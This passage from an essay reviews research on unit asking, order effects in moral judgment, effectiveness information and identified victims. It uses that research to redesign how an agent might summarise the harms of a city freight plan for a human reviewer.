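| 20 children (Study 2) | 81.9 | 76.2 | – |
| 20 adults (Study 2) | 77.6 | 70.8 | – |
| 20 children (Study 3) | 82.1 | 79.8 | 87.3 |

In the first two studies, unit asking lowered the rating (d = 0.20, 0.28 and 0.32), though Study 2 found no difference for a mixed group of children and adults. Moche and colleagues suspected that people who had just backed one project felt they had done their part, or felt that less money remained. So in Study 3 they told some participants about all 20 children at the start and asked them to rate one of those 20 first. That version raised the rating (d of about 0.34).

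The better version of unit asking made the project more attractive but did not make people distinguish more sharply between one child and 20. People who first rated one of the 20 children gave that child 80.4 and all 20 together 87.3, a gap of 7 points. Those who first rated a child from another project gave that child 64 and the 20 children 79.8, a gap of 16. The sums of money that participants named hardly supported this version either, and Moche and colleagues judged those answers too noisy to rely on.

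They also describe a study closer to public policy, in which Johnson and Finkel asked how much the United States should spend to prolong 100 American lives. Asking first about one life clearly affected the answers, even though nobody told respondents that this person was one of the 100.

Judgments of the freight plan would depend heavily on whether the harm is presented as deaths or as individual risk. A reviewer who first decides what the city should spend to prevent one death from exhaust has a sensible basis for judging two a year. A reviewer asked first about one resident's 1-in-2-million risk may well say that preventing it is worth nothing, and if they then try to be consistent, they will say the same of 4 million such risks.

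### Starting with the lesser harm

Kogut and Ritov's donors were not affected by which side of the page an option appeared on, but order does affect how strongly people condemn wrongdoing. In *Reluctance to Downplay*, published in *Psychological Science*, Amanda Geiser, Ike Silver and Deborah Small report seven experiments on this with 6,075 American adults. People who judged the lesser of two wrongs first readily condemned the worse one more strongly. People who judged the worse one first distinguished less between the two and often condemned them equally.

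An early version, *Reluctance to Downplay Harm* (Geiser, Silver and Small, 2022), reports an experiment in which 1,168 people chose a punishment from 0 to 10 for the sexual misconduct of the comedian Louis CK and for that of the film producer Harvey Weinstein, which the researchers treated as the graver case. Those who judged Louis CK first gave him 4.9 on average and Weinstein 7.8. Those who judged Weinstein first gave him 7.6 and Louis CK 5.5. The gap was smaller when Weinstein came first (2.1 rather than 2.9), mainly because people punished Louis CK more. The share who gave both men the same punishment was also higher, at 17 per cent rather than 6.

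The pattern also held for crimes that differed only in the number of victims, such as a knife attack on one elderly person and a similar attack on two. In another experiment, people saw pairs of cases together, including a drunk driver who killed three people and another who killed one. They were more likely to call for equal punishment when asked which driver deserved "less" than when asked which deserved "more".

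In USC Marshall's *New Study Explores People's Reluctance to Downplay Moral Transgressions*, Silver argues that calling one wrong less bad than another can look like making light of it, which reflects badly on the person judging. Consistent with this, the asymmetry was larger for judgments that bear on the judge's character.

If the same reluctance affects harms in a plan, a summary that opens with the worst harm will make the reviewer see less difference between the harms below it. Listing the harms from least to greatest would require the agent to decide whether Maria Keller's death is worse than the exhaust deaths, which is the question in dispute. A reviewer who stopped reading after a quarter of the page would also learn about the traffic and miss the deaths. It seems safer to keep the deaths at the top and ask which harm is worse, never which is less serious. The effect may not carry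 over to a freight plan, though, because nobody in one has committed a crime.

### Telling people what works

A summary could also state how much good or harm each option does per dollar, though evidence from charities suggests that this has less effect than one would hope. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman combined 416 effects from 124 papers, with 74,797 participants, in *Meta-analyses on charitable giving clarify evidence for empathic and effective altruism* (2026). People who thought a gift would be more effective tended to give more (r = 0.42), but when researchers changed the information about effectiveness, giving barely changed (r = 0.03).

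The two figures are compatible because people who already like a charity may conclude that it is effective, which would produce a correlation even if new facts changed nobody's mind. The second estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.17. The upper end would correspond to a d of about 0.35, which is a useful effect.

Numbers can increase giving compared with no information. In a preregistered experiment from *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, people who read the measured results of a cash-transfer programme gave more than a control group. A philosophical argument for giving also increased donations, and one recipient's own story increased them the most.

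Prompting people to think about effectiveness had a weaker effect in *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers*. Participants judged people who had given larger or smaller amounts of help, and some first answered a question about how much good the helper had done. The question did not make their opinions follow the amount more closely in any of the eight stories. In five, it made them think slightly better of helpers regardless of the amount, much as unit asking raised the rating of one child as well as that of 20.

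### The freight summary, rewritten

The version below puts totals beside each person's share, shows who bears each harm, gives a typical case for the dispersed harms and states a rule for adding them up. It covers ten years and uses the plan's earlier figures. It assumes that cheaper freight saves each resident $20 a year, and that 40,000 residents have lung disease and face 50 times the average risk from exhaust.

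> If you approve this plan, Maria Keller, who lives beside the depot, will almost certainly die unless she moves away. Exhaust will kill about 20 other residents over ten years. Everyone in the city will lose three minutes a day in traffic.

| Who | What each person can expect over ten years | Total | Total if the depot moves to the edge of the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Keller | Almost certain death | 1 death | 0 |
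| 40,000 residents with lung disease | A 1-in-4,000 chance of death from exhaust | 10 deaths | 20 deaths |
| The other 3.96 million residents | A 1-in-400,000 chance of death from exhaust | 10 deaths | 20 deaths |
| All 4 million residents | 180 hours lost in traffic | 730 million hours, or 83,000 person-years | Not yet calculated |
| All 4 million residents | $200 saved on shopping | $800 million | Not yet calculated |

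> A typical person killed by the exhaust is over 70, already has heart or lung disease and dies some years early. Under the plan, a typical commuter gets home a minute or two later each evening. If a death is valued at $10 million and an hour of lost time at $10, the plan costs residents $6.7 billion more than it saves them. If lost time is left out, it saves them $590 million more than it costs.

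Splitting the exhaust deaths into two rows shows that half of them occur among 1 per cent of residents, which an average risk would hide. The last column gives the reviewer something to compare the plan with. There is some evidence for that part of the layout, because most of Erlandsson's participants saw projects in similar tables, but they were online survey respondents choosing whom to help. None of the experiments described here tested a per-person share beside a total, or a row for each harmed group, on anyone who had to approve a plan.

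The new summary is also longer and takes nearly a minute to read. A reviewer who approves it after 20 seconds will have read about all three harms in the opening lines, but will have reached only the first rows of the table and missed the totals for lost time and money.

### Describing a typical victim

The sentence about the typical exhaust victim is the device most likely to mislead. *What works to increase charitable donations?* (2022), which draws on 21 systematic reviews, lists emphasising individual beneficiaries among the best-supported ways to raise gifts. But the average effect of the interventions it covers is small (r = 0.08), and that figure may be too high. Meta-analyses of published studies tend to overstate effects, and replications find weaker ones, according to 2026 research described in UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually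 replicate*.

The evidence that describing a single victim increases support is even weaker for policy decisions. *The elusive power of the individual victim* cites studies in which stories about individuals led to less support for a policy than statistics did, and in its own experiments appeals about one victim did no better than appeals about many. When people allocated vaccines in *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making*, identifying a single recipient had no effect or a negative one in two of three experiments. The negative effect was associated with emotional reactance, the irritation people feel when they think someone is pushing them. Identifying a group worked more consistently.

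If describing a victim affects judgment, it favours whichever harm is described, as the photograph of one victim did in the tainted-food experiment summarised by the Kellogg School of Management. An agent that described the man with heart disease but not the commuter would tilt the decision in the same way. A careless choice of victim would also tilt it. When people had to choose in Erlandsson's experiments, 89 per cent would rather treat six children than six adults, and 78 per cent would rather treat six women than six men. An agent that chose a girl with asthma as its typical victim could therefore strengthen the case against the exhaust without changing any numbers. A partial safeguard is to require the agent to describe the most common kind of victim for every harm, in one plain sentence of about the same length.

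Describing victims as one group can increase donations without singling anyone out. Donors gave as much to eight children described as a family as to one child, and *More for the many* found higher gifts for endangered animals shown moving in unison. Grouping also made judgments of the victims more extreme, which helped those with attractive traits. Small changes of wording may not be enough to raise donations. *Framing Effects in Persuasive Messaging* (Garinther, 2021) found that students felt more sympathy for "15 individuals who work for a small accounting company" than for a company made up of 15 people, but the same change did not increase donations to refugees.

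### A fixed rule for adding up

A rule protects the reviewer from an agent that calls a loss "minor", but choosing the rule also decides moral questions for the reviewer. Under the rule in the rewritten summary, lost time accounts for 97 per cent of the harm, and the 21 deaths make almost no difference to the result. A follower of Scanlon would object that no number of three-minute delays should count against a death. Without the delays, the plan's result changes from a loss of $6.7 billion to a gain of $590 million, so the objection seems to favour the plan.

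The objection that three minutes is too trivial to count doesn't justify the plan if it is applied consistently. The $20 a year that each resident saves on shopping is about 5 cents a day, which is surely just as trivial. Someone who leaves out both the time and the savings has 21 deaths and nothing to set against them, and should reject the plan. The plan looks justified when an analyst counts everybody's savings but ignores their lost time. An analyst could easily do this by accident, because money is simpler to add up than time.

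The $10 million figure comes from what people pay to remove tiny risks, and almost nobody would accept $10 million in exchange for certain death. Using the figure for Maria Keller therefore assumes that her death counts the same as one expected death from the exhaust, an assumption Frick would reject.

The rewritten summary gives the result with and without the contested item, which leaves the choice to the reviewer. Some RAND economists wanted to leave the generals a similar choice. No experiment described here has tested whether reviewers use both results or simply pick the one they like.

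A city should set the values and the time period before the agent drafts a plan, whichever rule it adopts. If an hour were valued at 80 cents instead of $10, the freight plan would break even with every death and delay counted.
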